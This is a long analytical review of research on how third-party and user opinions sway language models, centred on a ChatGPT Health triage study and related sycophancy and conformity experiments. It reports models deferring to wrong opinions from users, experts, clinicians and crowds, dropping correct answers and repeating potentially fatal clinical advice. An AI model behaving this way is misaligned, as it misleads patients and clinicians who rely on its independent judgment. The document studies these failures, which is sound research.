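A shift is any difference between the letter a variant received and the letter the same vignette received at baseline, with nothing added. Shifts were four times as common with the remark as without it. The counts alone give an odds ratio of (32/208)/(8/232), or about 4.5, which doesn't explain the figure of 11.7.

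It comes from a statistical model that gives each vignette its own tendency to shift:

log odds of a shift in vignette *i* = *a*ᵢ + *b* × remark,

where "remark" is 1 if the message contains it and 0 if not. The number *a*ᵢ is high for vignettes that shift easily and very low for those that hardly ever do. The reported odds ratio is e to the power *b*, which compares a vignette with itself. It is larger than the raw ratio because the raw ratio mixes the vignettes that move with many that don't.

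Suppose all 40 shifts came from six of the 30 vignettes. For those six, 8 of 48 answers would shift without the remark and 32 of 48 with it. The odds would rise from 8/40 = 0.2 to 32/16 = 2, a ratio of 10. Answers to the other 24 vignettes would never shift, adding 192 unshifted answers to each group. The totals would then be 8 of 240 and 32 of 240, which gives the raw ratio of 4.5. The ratio of 10 describes the remark's effect on cases where the answer can shift, while 4.5 describes its effect across all the edge cases.

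Across the edge cases, the remark raised the share of shifted answers by ten percentage points. It would make a shift twelve times as likely only in a vignette where the answer almost never shifts without the remark.

Even the fourfold figure may slightly overstate the remark's effect. The supplement names the White man with no remark and no obstacle as the reference condition. If his answers are the baseline, 30 of the 240 answers without the remark are compared with themselves and could not have shifted. Without those 30, 8 of 210 answers shifted, or 3.8 percent, and shifts were 3.5 times as common with the remark.

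Without the remark, the answers rarely changed across separate runs, even though the prompts differed in race, gender and obstacle to care, which suggests there was little noise. The sentence about an obstacle also had little effect. It is only a rough control for adding any sentence, because an obstacle is relevant to the advice and the sentence came at the end of the message instead of the beginning. Still, something about the remark probably did change the answers.

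### Which way the answers moved

Of the 40 shifts in edge cases, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. The abstract describes the 21 as "the majority", but a split this close could easily arise by chance. The count also includes the eight shifts that happened without any remark, and the supplement doesn't separate these by direction.

The totals still limit how the 32 shifts with the remark could have split between up and down. If all eight shifts without the remark went down, then 13 of the 32 went down and 19 went up. If none of the eight did, then 21 went down and 11 went up. So at least 11 answers became more urgent when, by the authors' account, somebody was playing the symptoms down. Subtracting the eight shifts without the remark puts the remark's net effect on 240 answers somewhere between 14 extra moves up and 18 extra moves down.

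If the relatives' remarks all played symptoms down, the upward shifts went against them, so ChatGPT Health doesn't seem to simply adopt the relative's view. A dismissive relative may sometimes make its response more cautious, perhaps because the remark suggests that the patient may not be getting help at home. Or perhaps any comment at the start of the message can change a decision that was already close. If some of the remarks were alarming, the upward shifts might be deference too. A version with alarming relatives, coded separately, would have distinguished these explanations.

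The shifts also did little harm by the study's own standard. Only 3 of the 480 answers to edge cases, with or without the remark, fell below the less urgent of the two acceptable levels, so almost every downward shift ended at a level the physicians had approved. For the swollen calf, that would mean advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency room.

Edge cases lie close to the threshold for the more urgent level, so a little evidence of safety can reasonably shift the advice to a less urgent one. A shift to more urgent advice is harder to defend when a relative has said that the symptoms are nothing much. The result shows that the advice was unstable in close cases, but it isn't good evidence that ChatGPT Health gives too much weight to what relatives say.

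### What the press made of it

Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?* said the tool was almost 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms. This reads an odds ratio as a probability ratio, leaves out the restriction to edge cases and treats every shift as a downward one. Epocrates' *chatgpt under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, a summary for clinicians, gave the odds ratio of 11.7 for a marked shift "toward less urgent care" and also didn't mention edge cases. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later benchmark, makes the same mistake in its introduction, where it describes a family member's dismissal as moving the tool to lower urgency with an odds ratio of 11.7.

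The study's other headline number is how often ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the physicians' standard calls for. It did so in 33 of 64 emergency answers, or 51.6 percent. This rate doesn't measure how the tool treats a relative's opinion, because the 64 answers cover all 16 variants, half of which include no remark from a relative. Several of the under-triaged answers printed in the study were for patients whose relatives had said nothing. The answers also come from only four vignettes, so the rate is evidence about how the tool handled two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures.

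### Did the clear cases resist?

In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage fell from 17.9 percent without the remark to 13.4 percent with it, but the difference isn't significant. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the contrast with edge cases to uncertainty. They argue that the remark can shift the answer when two triage levels are both defensible, but that the clinical signs in a clear case are strong enough to prevent this.

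This explanation is sensible, and it's also what we'd expect from the arithmetic of thresholds. But the study is a weaker test of it than it seems, because the team counted any shift, up or down, in edge cases but only under-triage in clear cases. So a move from C to D after the remark would count in an edge case but not in a clear one.

A relative's remark also had little room to lower the advice in the clear cases that ChatGPT Health most often got wrong, because that advice was already too low nearly every time. Of the 35 under-triaged answers, 28 came from the two asthma vignettes, which had only 32 answers between them.

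Other parts of the data are better evidence that the tool resists a relative's reassurance. Half of the 160 messages about clear level C cases contained the remark, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged only 2 of the 160. After the first round of peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) and tested them in the same 16 variants. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 answers, including the 64 to messages with the remark. This test took place on January 27 and the main one ran from January 9 to 11, so OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between. Still, the result suggests that a relative's reassurance doesn't easily change the tool's advice in an unmistakable emergency.

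### What the reviewers doubted

*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' reports together with the replies. One reviewer pointed out that the remark had a significant effect only in edge cases and asked why. Ramaswamy and colleagues attributed this to uncertainty and corrected their abstract, which had not made clear that the 11.7 figure applied only to edge cases. Later summaries left out this restriction.

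The same reviewer thought that no real patient would write messages like these, and asked whether the team had tried other wordings. The team replied that it had used a single template without revising it, and that it needed a standard format to separate the effect of the remark from differences in writing style. That is a fair defence of comparing messages with and without the remark, but it doesn't show that the effect would be the same size in an ordinary message, where the relative's opinion might come after the symptoms or in the middle of a long story.

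Another reviewer also questioned whether the vignettes resembled what consumers write. The authors replied that complete, well-organized cases give a tool the best possible conditions, so its real error rate is probably higher. I doubt that this reasoning applies to the relative's remark, if it is sound at all. A real user can say more about what the relative saw, and a chatbot that is free to ask questions can find out.

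The reviewer who had asked about other wordings also objected to the number 960. If race, gender and obstacles barely change the answers, then 16 variants of a vignette are closer to one test repeated 16 times than to 16 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed and said so in the published discussion. The evidence about the relatives' remark therefore comes from 30 edge vignettes (15 scenarios in two versions each), all tested on one product over three days.

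### A clear case that did not resist

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) suspected that the format of the test had produced much of the reported failure. They could not get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment* they tested general models through the developers' APIs. In one part of the work, they gave two models all 16 variants of the original prompt without measurements for each of the two emergencies. The table counts the answers that sent the patient to emergency care, the correct level for both.

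| Model | Ketoacidosis, no remark | Ketoacidosis, remark | Asthma, no remark | Asthma, remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The ketoacidosis patient has type 1 diabetes and is very thirsty, urinating a lot and slightly nauseated. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended the emergency room every time without the remark, but only one time in eight with it. This case was supposed to be clear enough to prevent such a change, because the physicians accepted only the emergency room as an answer and the model had chosen it without the remark.

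ChatGPT Health had received the same messages and gave the right level in all 16 variants, as did GPT-5.2. Whether the remark sways the answer therefore depends at least partly on the model, and it can't be predicted from how clear the case looks to a physician. It may also depend on settings, since GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode on and Claude Opus ran without extended thinking.

If the remark had no effect, a difference as large as the 8 against 1 for ketoacidosis would arise by chance about once in 700 tries (by Fisher's exact test). The asthma difference, 5 against 2, would arise almost one time in three, so it adds little evidence. But the eight variants all describe one person with one set of symptoms, and differ only in race, gender and whether there is an obstacle to care. The result therefore shows that these remarks changed this model's judgment in this case. Estimating how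 often that would happen in clear cases generally would require testing many more of them.

The explanation from uncertainty could still be right if the uncertainty that matters is the model's own, since a case can be clear to physicians and still be close for a model. Claude Opus gave the correct letter eight times in a row, which shows that it was above its threshold for emergency care but not how far above. If it was barely above, a little reassurance would change all the answers at once, just as it does in an edge case, and the physicians' agreement would not protect a patient from that.

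The push was almost certainly unjustified in either case. A relative's reassurance is weak evidence because nobody can tell by looking whether someone has ketoacidosis. For a person with type 1 diabetes and these symptoms, waiting risks far more harm than a needless trip. The remark should not have changed the answer unless it included a medical finding, such as a normal ketone test.

### How the answer format moves the score

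All of these results come from messages that had to be answered with a single letter, and that restriction changes triage scores even when the message doesn't mention a relative. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first showed this with an asthma case of their own. They gave five models the same facts 25 times in each of two formats, one that forced the model to choose a letter and one that let it answer freely. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

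After a second, more careful study, the group withdrew the general claim in an early version of the paper, which was roughly that letters make models look worse than they are. For the second study, they took all 60 original vignettes, without the remark, and had a clinician check versions rewritten in a patient's language. Six models then answered in four formats.

| Message | Answer | Correct, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
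|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, original template | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's language | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the models did better when they chose a letter. Given the same patient-style messages, they under-triaged about 21 percent of emergencies that way and 50 percent when they wrote freely. The 50 percent happens to be close to the 51.6 percent that Ramaswamy and colleagues found, though their figure came from the letter format.

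The scoring explains part of the difference. Two other language models read the free answers and assigned each a letter, and every free answer they marked as under-triage had received a C, meaning "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers were conditional plans. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or there was no way to check. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they gave this a C. A clinician who reviewed 23 of the free answers thought 20 were safe. The clinician also did not think the asthma case clearly needed the emergency room, which casts some doubt on the standard behind most of the original failures.

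The direction of the effect also differs between models. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the patient-style messages to three smaller models whose inner workings can be inspected. The smallest, Gemma 3 4B, scored 16.7 percentage points higher when it answered freely than when it chose a letter. Gemma 3 12B scored 10 points lower when it answered freely, and Qwen3-8B scored 6.7 points lower, though the Qwen difference could well be due to chance. When a case's rating changed between formats, it usually moved by one triage level.

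Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same forced-letter format with and without the relative's remark, so the format can't by itself account for the rise from 8 shifts to 32. But it may well have determined the size of that rise. Having to choose a letter turns a small change in the model's judgment into a whole step when the case is close to a boundary, and hides the change when it isn't. In a free answer, the same remark might change only the conditions, so that "go now" becomes "go now if you start vomiting". A count of letters would miss that change or exaggerate it.

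Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran one small test of the remark and the prompt format together. They took the asthma and ketoacidosis messages from a White woman that included both the remark and an obstacle to care, and removed the exam-like instructions in steps. Some of the five models then gave better advice and others gave worse advice, depending on the case. Their larger study of formats left out the remark, so it can't show whether models are harder to sway when they write freely.

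### OpenAI's reply and later tests

According to Medical Economics, an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the study but said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. The company also said that it continuously updates the model, Pulse Today reported.

The first point has some merit. Of the free-form answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 37 percent included at least one question for the patient, which the original template had forbidden. But conversation might not protect a user from a relative's reassurance. A follow-up question could reveal that the sister has not looked at the leg, or it could give the user a chance to repeat the sister's opinion. The second point could count for or against the product, because continued changes may have removed the fault or introduced a worse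 one, and only a new test would show which.

The later tests deal mostly with triage in general. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used nearly the same four levels as the ChatGPT Health test and found that the chatbots under-triaged 5.5 percent of emergencies, compared with 51.6 percent for ChatGPT Health. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 cases were psychiatric and the messages clinically complete. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to send more people for urgent care unnecessarily, so a low under-triage rate may come from general caution more than from good judgment.

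Marimuthu and colleagues reused the released cases, including those added after review, to test four small open models. They too found that the wording of the task mattered. When they limited the reasoning to two or three sentences, DeepSeek-R1 7B lost 20.5 percentage points of accuracy and Mistral 7B gained 15.4. They left out every variant with a relative's remark to get a clean baseline, and they plan to run all 16 conditions next.

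## The same opinion from the user, an acquaintance or an expert

Every remark in the ChatGPT Health test came from the patient's family or friends, so the results can't show whether the speaker mattered. "It's nothing" might have changed the answers more if the patient had believed it too, or if a doctor had said it. Testing this requires keeping the opinion the same and changing only who holds it.

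### One forecast asked several ways

In one of the tasks that Atwell and colleagues used for this, a model reads the first part of a negotiation and estimates how likely it is to end in a deal. It also gets a piece of evidence that makes a deal more likely, such as both speakers being willing to compromise. The model answers each of these questions separately:

1. How likely is a deal? (the *prior*)
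2. Suppose there is a deal. How likely is the willingness to compromise? (the *likelihood*)
3. Suppose there is no deal. How likely is it then? (the *alternative likelihood*)
4. Suppose we know that both speakers are willing to compromise. How likely is a deal? (the *posterior*, with no opinion)
5. Somebody with a common first name believes there will be a deal because both speakers are willing to compromise. How likely is a deal?
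6. "I believe" there will be a deal, for the same reason. How likely is a deal?

The first three answers determine what the fourth should be. With X for the deal and E for the evidence, Bayes' rule gives

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))].

Suppose a model answers 40, 60 and 30 percent to the first three questions (these figures are invented). Its posterior should then be 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 57 percent. If it answers 65 percent to the fourth question, it has overreacted to the evidence, judging by its first three answers. If it then answers 67 percent when the opinion comes from a third party and 75 percent when it comes from the user, the opinions have pushed it further from 57. This method doesn't require an external correct answer, so it also works for moral questions, where people disagree about what is correct.

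The target of 57 percent is the same in all three versions because the formula gives the opinion no weight. That is fair only if the opinion provides no evidence. *Pander Score* (2026), another measure of deference, handles this problem by choosing questions on which users are very unlikely to have information the model lacks, which rules out questions about a user's own leg.

### How far the speaker moved the models

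Atwell and colleagues measured each shift as a change in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The table gives the results for a single direct estimate. Its last column, calculated from the total, shows how the user's opinion would change an estimate of 50 percent.

| Model | Third party's opinion | Extra if it is the user's | Total | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 | 76% |
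| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.551 | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.641 | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.294 | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.398 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.152 | 54% |

The user's opinion shifted all six models' judgments more than the third party's did, and the difference was statistically significant for each model. The third party's opinion did not move the two Llama models, but it moved Claude Haiku 4.5 about half as far as the user's did and GPT-4o mini about four-fifths as far. The general finding that models respond much more to the user than to anyone else therefore fits the smallest models well but is a poor description of GPT-4o mini.

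The wording of the prompts makes these figures harder to interpret. The fourth question presents the evidence as known, while the fifth and sixth mention it only as the speaker's reason. A careful model should give a reported reason slightly less weight than an established fact, which would lower its estimate and make the opinion's effect look smaller. This may be why the third party's shift is slightly negative in the Llama models. The wording could also inflate the user's extra shift, because a user vouches for their own reason but not for one they report from someone else. Some of the apparent deference to the user may therefore be ordinary trust in the user's facts.

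When Atwell and colleagues replaced "believes" with "is pretty sure" in the prompts for Llama 3.2 3B, the total shift rose to 1.11 and the third party's share rose from slightly negative to 0.25.

The models forecast conversations, judged whether an action was moral, and judged whether a behaviour was socially acceptable, given the country as evidence. None of these tasks was medical, and in all of them the third party had no role, expertise or special access to the facts. A relative who has watched a patient all morning has at least special access to the facts.

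### What calibration and training changed

Moving towards the user's opinion can bring a model closer to its Bayesian target. The opinion increased GPT-4o mini's typical error by 0.097, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the model had already overreacted to the evidence, but reduced it by 0.104 when the model had underreacted. This is mostly arithmetic, because raising an estimate reduces the error if the estimate was too low and increases it if it was too high. Atwell and colleagues rightly describe the improvement as being right for the wrong reason.

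They also tried to correct the estimates afterward by adjusting each model's priors to match how often the outcomes occurred, then multiplying its posterior odds by the same factor as its prior odds. Adjusting the priors alone increased the Bayesian error, while adjusting both the priors and the posteriors reduced it. But this method can't make a model less sycophantic, because it multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the prompt contains an opinion. The ratio between the odds with and without an opinion therefore stays the same, except when an estimate is exactly 0 or 100 percent. Consistent with this, GPT-4o mini's total shift was 0.398 before calibration and 0.402 after it.

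Atwell and colleagues got a larger effect from training. They tried two methods on Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the table. For *BayesSFT*, they selected the 600 answers without opinions that best obeyed Bayes' rule and trained the model to give those answers in all three versions of the prompt. For *BayesDPO*, they showed the model pairs of answers and rewarded the answer in each pair that was closer to the Bayesian target.

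| Llama 3.2 1B | Third party's opinion | Extra if it is the user's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |
| After BayesSFT | 0.657 | 0.120 | 0.776 |
| After BayesDPO | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.696 |

Both methods reduced the total shift and the advantage of the user over the third party. BayesSFT did so largely by making the third party's opinion much more influential, which makes it a poor choice for anyone worried about the effect of reassuring relatives. When the researchers sampled five estimates per question instead of one, the total shift was larger after BayesSFT than before training (0.774 compared with 0.505). BayesDPO lowered it to 0.344 and left the third party's effect almost unchanged, so it looks like the better method, though results from one very small model are weak evidence for either.

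### Friends, experts and "we"

A first name gives no information about how much a person knows. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) described the speaker. They asked 14 open-weight models (models anyone can download) 42,608 factual questions, first alone and then with a correct or an incorrect opinion. They worded the opinion in 21 ways, grouped into eight dimensions: the user's expertise, the confidence of the claim, its external source, whether the user or the AI has the higher standing, social pressure, unity between user and model, the stakes, and whether the user can still change course. The external sources were a friend, a friend who is an expert, an unknown expert, an article and ChatGPT.

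The scoring sorts answers by whether the model was right on its own and whether the opinion was right, which separates following a correct opinion from following a wrong one.

| Model alone | Opinion | What the rate counts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Drops its right answer | 19.5% |
| Wrong | Right | Changes to the right answer | 52.8% |
| Right | Right | Drops its right answer anyway | 4.5% |
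| Wrong | Wrong | Finds the right answer anyway | 9.6% |

A single rate of changed answers would combine the first row, which measures a failure, with the second, which measures a desirable change. The averages suggest that models can tell correct opinions from wrong ones to some extent, but they do this less well on hard questions. On the easiest geography questions, models dropped a right answer for a wrong opinion 10.7 percent of the time and accepted a right correction 63.7 percent of the time. On the hardest, the rates were 43.2 and 43.3 percent.

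The strongest wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which reduced accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28 percent, when X was wrong. Seo and colleagues suspect that this wording changes the task, because a model told what "we" think may simply continue the scene. The next strongest was a wrong answer from "an expert in this area", which reduced accuracy by 16 points. No version of the user's own "I think" reduced it as much, even when the user claimed to be very sure or to be an expert. So an outside expert can have more influence than the user, whereas Atwell and colleagues found that the user had more influence than a third party with no credentials.

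Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found an even wider gap between experts and friends. They told four models how friends, experts or other language models had answered yes-or-no questions. When nine experts agreed on a wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave that answer 36.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.0 percent when nine other language models agreed on it. Friends swayed the models about as often as other language models did. In a second experiment, the models saw conflicting answers from one person, either a friend or an expert, and one other language model. When a model changed its answer to a reading question, it moved towards the expert's answer 91 percent of the time, but towards the friend's only 40 percent.

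The experiment was designed so that the experts were right only half the time, so following them didn't help. But the prompts gave no information about the experts' accuracy, and experts outside the experiment are usually right more often than friends, so ranking experts above friends is reasonable. Whether the size of the gap is also reasonable depends on how accurate the experts are.

An earlier experiment found a much weaker effect of authority. In *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024) had one model recommend answers to three others, now old, while claiming one of five levels of expertise. The recommendations were very influential, but claiming more authority or confidence added only a little. Recommendations that came with an explanation were less influential overall, perhaps because the explanation gave the receiving model something to find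 fault with. Each model was more reluctant to follow a wrong recommendation on tasks it usually got right without help.

### When the user claims to be a doctor

The evidence about users who claim expertise looks contradictory. Seo and colleagues found that such claims made almost no difference, with accuracy varying by at most two percentage points across the wordings. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also found no effect. But *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested three small models, and the same wrong answer to a medical exam question misled all of them more when it came from a board-certified physician than when it came from a resident or a student.

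Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) also found an effect of rank in *Why LLMs Give In*, and their results help resolve the disagreement. They ran 1.2 million trials in which a user made a false medical claim to one of five models. When the claim came with the question, the odds that the model would accept it were 1.83 times as high for a physician as for a layperson. Acceptance rose from 2.0 percent for laypeople to 2.9 percent for physicians, a difference well within the range that Seo and colleagues regard as small. When the user made the claim only after the model had answered correctly, acceptance rose from 5.1 to 9.0 percent, which is harder to dismiss.

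In this study, though, medical students persuaded the models almost as well as physicians did, while nurses were barely more persuasive than laypeople. A qualified nurse has more professional experience than a student, so the models may be reacting to words associated with doctors rather than to experience.

### A clinician's wrong argument

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model read a case either alone or with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. Good lists included the correct diagnosis, while bad ones left it out and recommended steps that could delay care or hurt the patient. The models were instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

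The bad lists made models leave out the correct diagnosis more often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The good lists made models include the correct diagnosis 20.4 points more often, but a model could get that benefit by copying. Models also repeated the harmful advice. Of the steps that reviewers had rated as potentially fatal, models included an average of 32.1 percent in at least one of 20 runs and 5.3 percent in more than half of the runs. A doctor who reads a model's list may take it for a second opinion when part of it repeats the prompt.

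In a further experiment, the clinician argued with the model about its final diagnosis. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The table shows how often models switched to the clinician's diagnosis.

| Model | To a clinician who was right | To a clinician who was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
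| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3 to 27.5% | 5.6 to 7.3% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o agreed with clinicians almost as readily when they were wrong as when they were right, so its agreement was little use as a check. GPT-5 with reasoning gave in about four times as often to a clinician who was right as to one who was wrong, the best ratio in the table, but it still rejected nearly three-quarters of the valid corrections. These ratios are rough because the two columns cover different cases, and the cases a model got wrong may have been harder for it. Reasoning doesn't guarantee independence either. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning models can reason their way into accepting an incorrect suggestion when it comes with authority.

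Supporting reasons affected the models in opposite ways. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis 45.7 percent of the time when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, and 16.5 percent when the clinician only named it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 42.9 percent with reasons and 73.9 percent without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 may examine reasons critically but accept a bare statement as a professional's judgment. Accepting it would be sensible if the clinician had seen something that wasn't in the prompt, as clinicians in a hospital often have, but that wasn't the case here.

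Lopez and colleagues tested three models after adding a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's good and bad lists. With a bad list and no such statement, GPT-5 without reasoning named the correct diagnosis in 65.1 percent of runs, compared with 75.5 percent on its own. Adding the statement closed that gap, and it did the same for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 67.3 to 73.0 percent, slightly above the 70.5 percent it scored on its own. All three models kept the benefit of the good lists.

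This is close to how a model should treat testimony, since a speaker who admits doubt provides weaker evidence. But a correct diagnosis is still worth considering when the person suggesting it is unsure, because the model can check it against the case. The remedy was less reliable for dangerous advice, and GPT-5 still repeated many of the most harmful steps in at least some runs. A clinician who is confident but wrong also has no reason to add the statement, so the software might have to add it to everything.

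### Why a relative's remark could still change triage

A third party's opinion hardly moved several of the models that Atwell and colleagues tested, yet a relative's remark made ChatGPT Health change its advice in borderline cases four times as often. The results differ partly because the two studies count changes differently. Atwell and colleagues average the shifts, so moves towards the opinion and away from it cancel out. The ChatGPT Health triage study counted every change. Those changes split almost evenly between less and more urgent care, so averaging them might have made the relative's remark look weak too.

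Another difference is that Atwell and colleagues' third party mostly drew the conclusion the evidence already supported, whereas the relative played down symptoms the patient was describing. An opinion that contradicts the facts may change a model's answer without moving it toward that opinion. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, observed something similar in nine models whose simulated patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis. The models adopted that diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2 percent of conversations and switched to a diagnosis the patient hadn't proposed in another 19.5 percent. This could explain why some triage answers became more urgent after a reassurance, though the simulated patients insisted over three turns and the relative's remark appeared only once.

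Three other explanations are that the case was uncertain, that the answer scale was coarse, and that the remark implied what the user believed. The first two work together, because a small shift in log odds can change a coarse answer when the estimate is already close to a threshold. GPT-4o mini's third-party shift of 0.323 in log odds multiplies the odds by 1.38. Suppose a relative's reassurance divides the odds of an emergency by the same amount, and the threshold for seeking care today is 15 percent. Estimates between 15 and 19.6 percent would then fall below the threshold, and the advice would change only in those cases.

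Uncertainty is the explanation with the most experimental support, although most of the experiments used factual or diagnostic questions. Seo and colleagues' results by difficulty fit it, as do those of Ping and colleagues, who found that putting the verified answer in the developer's instructions cut acceptance of a false claim from 3.7 to 1.3 percent when the claim came with the question. Manoranjan and colleagues found that models adopted a patient's wrong diagnosis more often when it was close to the correct one, at 32.1 percent. The triage study compared clear and borderline cases, but it counted different outcomes in each. A better test would measure the model's confidence before the remark and check whether it predicts which answers change.

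Researchers have mostly tested the answer scale without the relative's remark. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, compared letter answers with free text but left the remark out. The yes-or-no experiment by Bajaj and Tiganj shows how much a coarse scale can hide. In Llama 3.3 70B, the only model whose internal probabilities they could read, nine friends who were wrong moved the odds about tenfold towards their answer. Yet the four models gave the friends' wrong answer only about one time in six, and they got roughly one question in nine wrong when the prompt included no opinion. To separate the effect of the scale from that of the remark, researchers would have to ask for both a letter and a probability of an emergency, with and without the relative's remark.

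The least tested explanation is that a relative's remark implies the user's own view. Atwell and colleagues' design can't isolate it. It can't be the full explanation, because in Seo and colleagues' study an outside expert's opinion moved models further than the same opinion stated by the user, and a hint of the user's view should not have more effect than the view itself. In triage, it is also unclear what the remark implies. Someone who writes to a chatbot after a relative says "it's nothing" may agree with the relative, or may be asking because they disagree.

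*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes two ways to test whether a model agrees to please the user or because it treats the user's opinion as evidence. Both use questions with known answers. In one, the user and an outside source back different wrong answers. In the other, the model is told that the user won't see its reply, which should reduce the user's influence if the model agrees only to please. A simpler test for triage would follow the relative's remark with either "and I agree" or "but I'm not convinced". If the advice changed equally in both cases, the relative's opinion would explain the change.

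## Several voices and repeated pressure

Most of the remarks so far came from one speaker who made them once. Real users often report that the whole family thinks the leg is fine, or argue when the chatbot tells them to see a doctor. Both can sway the model's answer more than a single remark does. Five people who have each looked at the leg know more than one person does, but someone who repeats "it's nothing" five times adds no evidence after the first time.

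### How the pull grows with the crowd

Asch's students made more errors as the number of opponents rose to three, and then the effect levelled off. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found a similar curve in six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model 100 times to fill the blank in a sentence, such as one about the "____ destruction" of the rainforest, and counted how often it gave each word. The model then chose among four words, first alone and then after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked a word it was less likely to choose.

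When the model itself had often written that word, a single participant raised the word's share by 22 percentage points, and ten participants raised it by 49. Almost all of the increase came by the fifth participant. Levelling off is sensible if the participants' answers might be copies of each other. For the invented friends with an even chance of sharing one account, going from five friends to ten lowers the combined likelihood ratio only from 0.76 to 0.73. But the prompts contained no information about how the participants had reached their answers, so the curve doesn't show that the models reasoned this way.

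The models were much harder to move towards words they had never written. Ten participants raised the share of such a word by 30 points if it was close in meaning to the model's preferred word and by 24 points if it was partly similar, but had no effect if its meaning was quite different. This fits the triage results, in which a relative's remark mostly shifted answers in cases where two were defensible. However, several words can fill a blank acceptably, and moving from "relentless" to a near synonym does no harm, so the study shows how easily a crowd moves a model but gives little evidence of how often the crowd makes it wrong.

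### When the majority is wrong

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested 11 models that are now old on 3,299 reasoning questions with known answers. Six other participants answered before the model did. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the largest models from five series abandoned an average of 23.5 percent of the answers they had got right alone. The figure ranged from 10.0 percent for Llama 3.1 405B to 39.7 percent for Gemma 2 27B. When the six had answered correctly in earlier rounds, the average rose to 31.3 percent. It is reasonable to give more weight to participants who have been right before, so part of that rise is defensible even though it led to more errors.

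The largest losses came from the reverse arrangement, in which the six participants were wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last one. The models abandoned 47.2 percent of their own right answers. Nobody had told them which earlier answers were wrong, so any distrust came from their own reading of those rounds. An unreliable source deserves little weight, but the models seem to have moved away from the participants' answers even when they would otherwise have given the same ones.

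*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) varied the peers' record more finely, from never having agreed with the model to always having agreed. When peers backed a plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5 14B kept 67.5 percent of its right answers if they had never agreed with it before, but only 54.0 percent if they always had. Past agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because a peer that shares all of the model's mistakes gains as much trust this way as one that shares its knowledge.

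Song and colleagues also found that models lost more right answers than they gained. The effect on accuracy follows from

accuracy with peers = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *U*,

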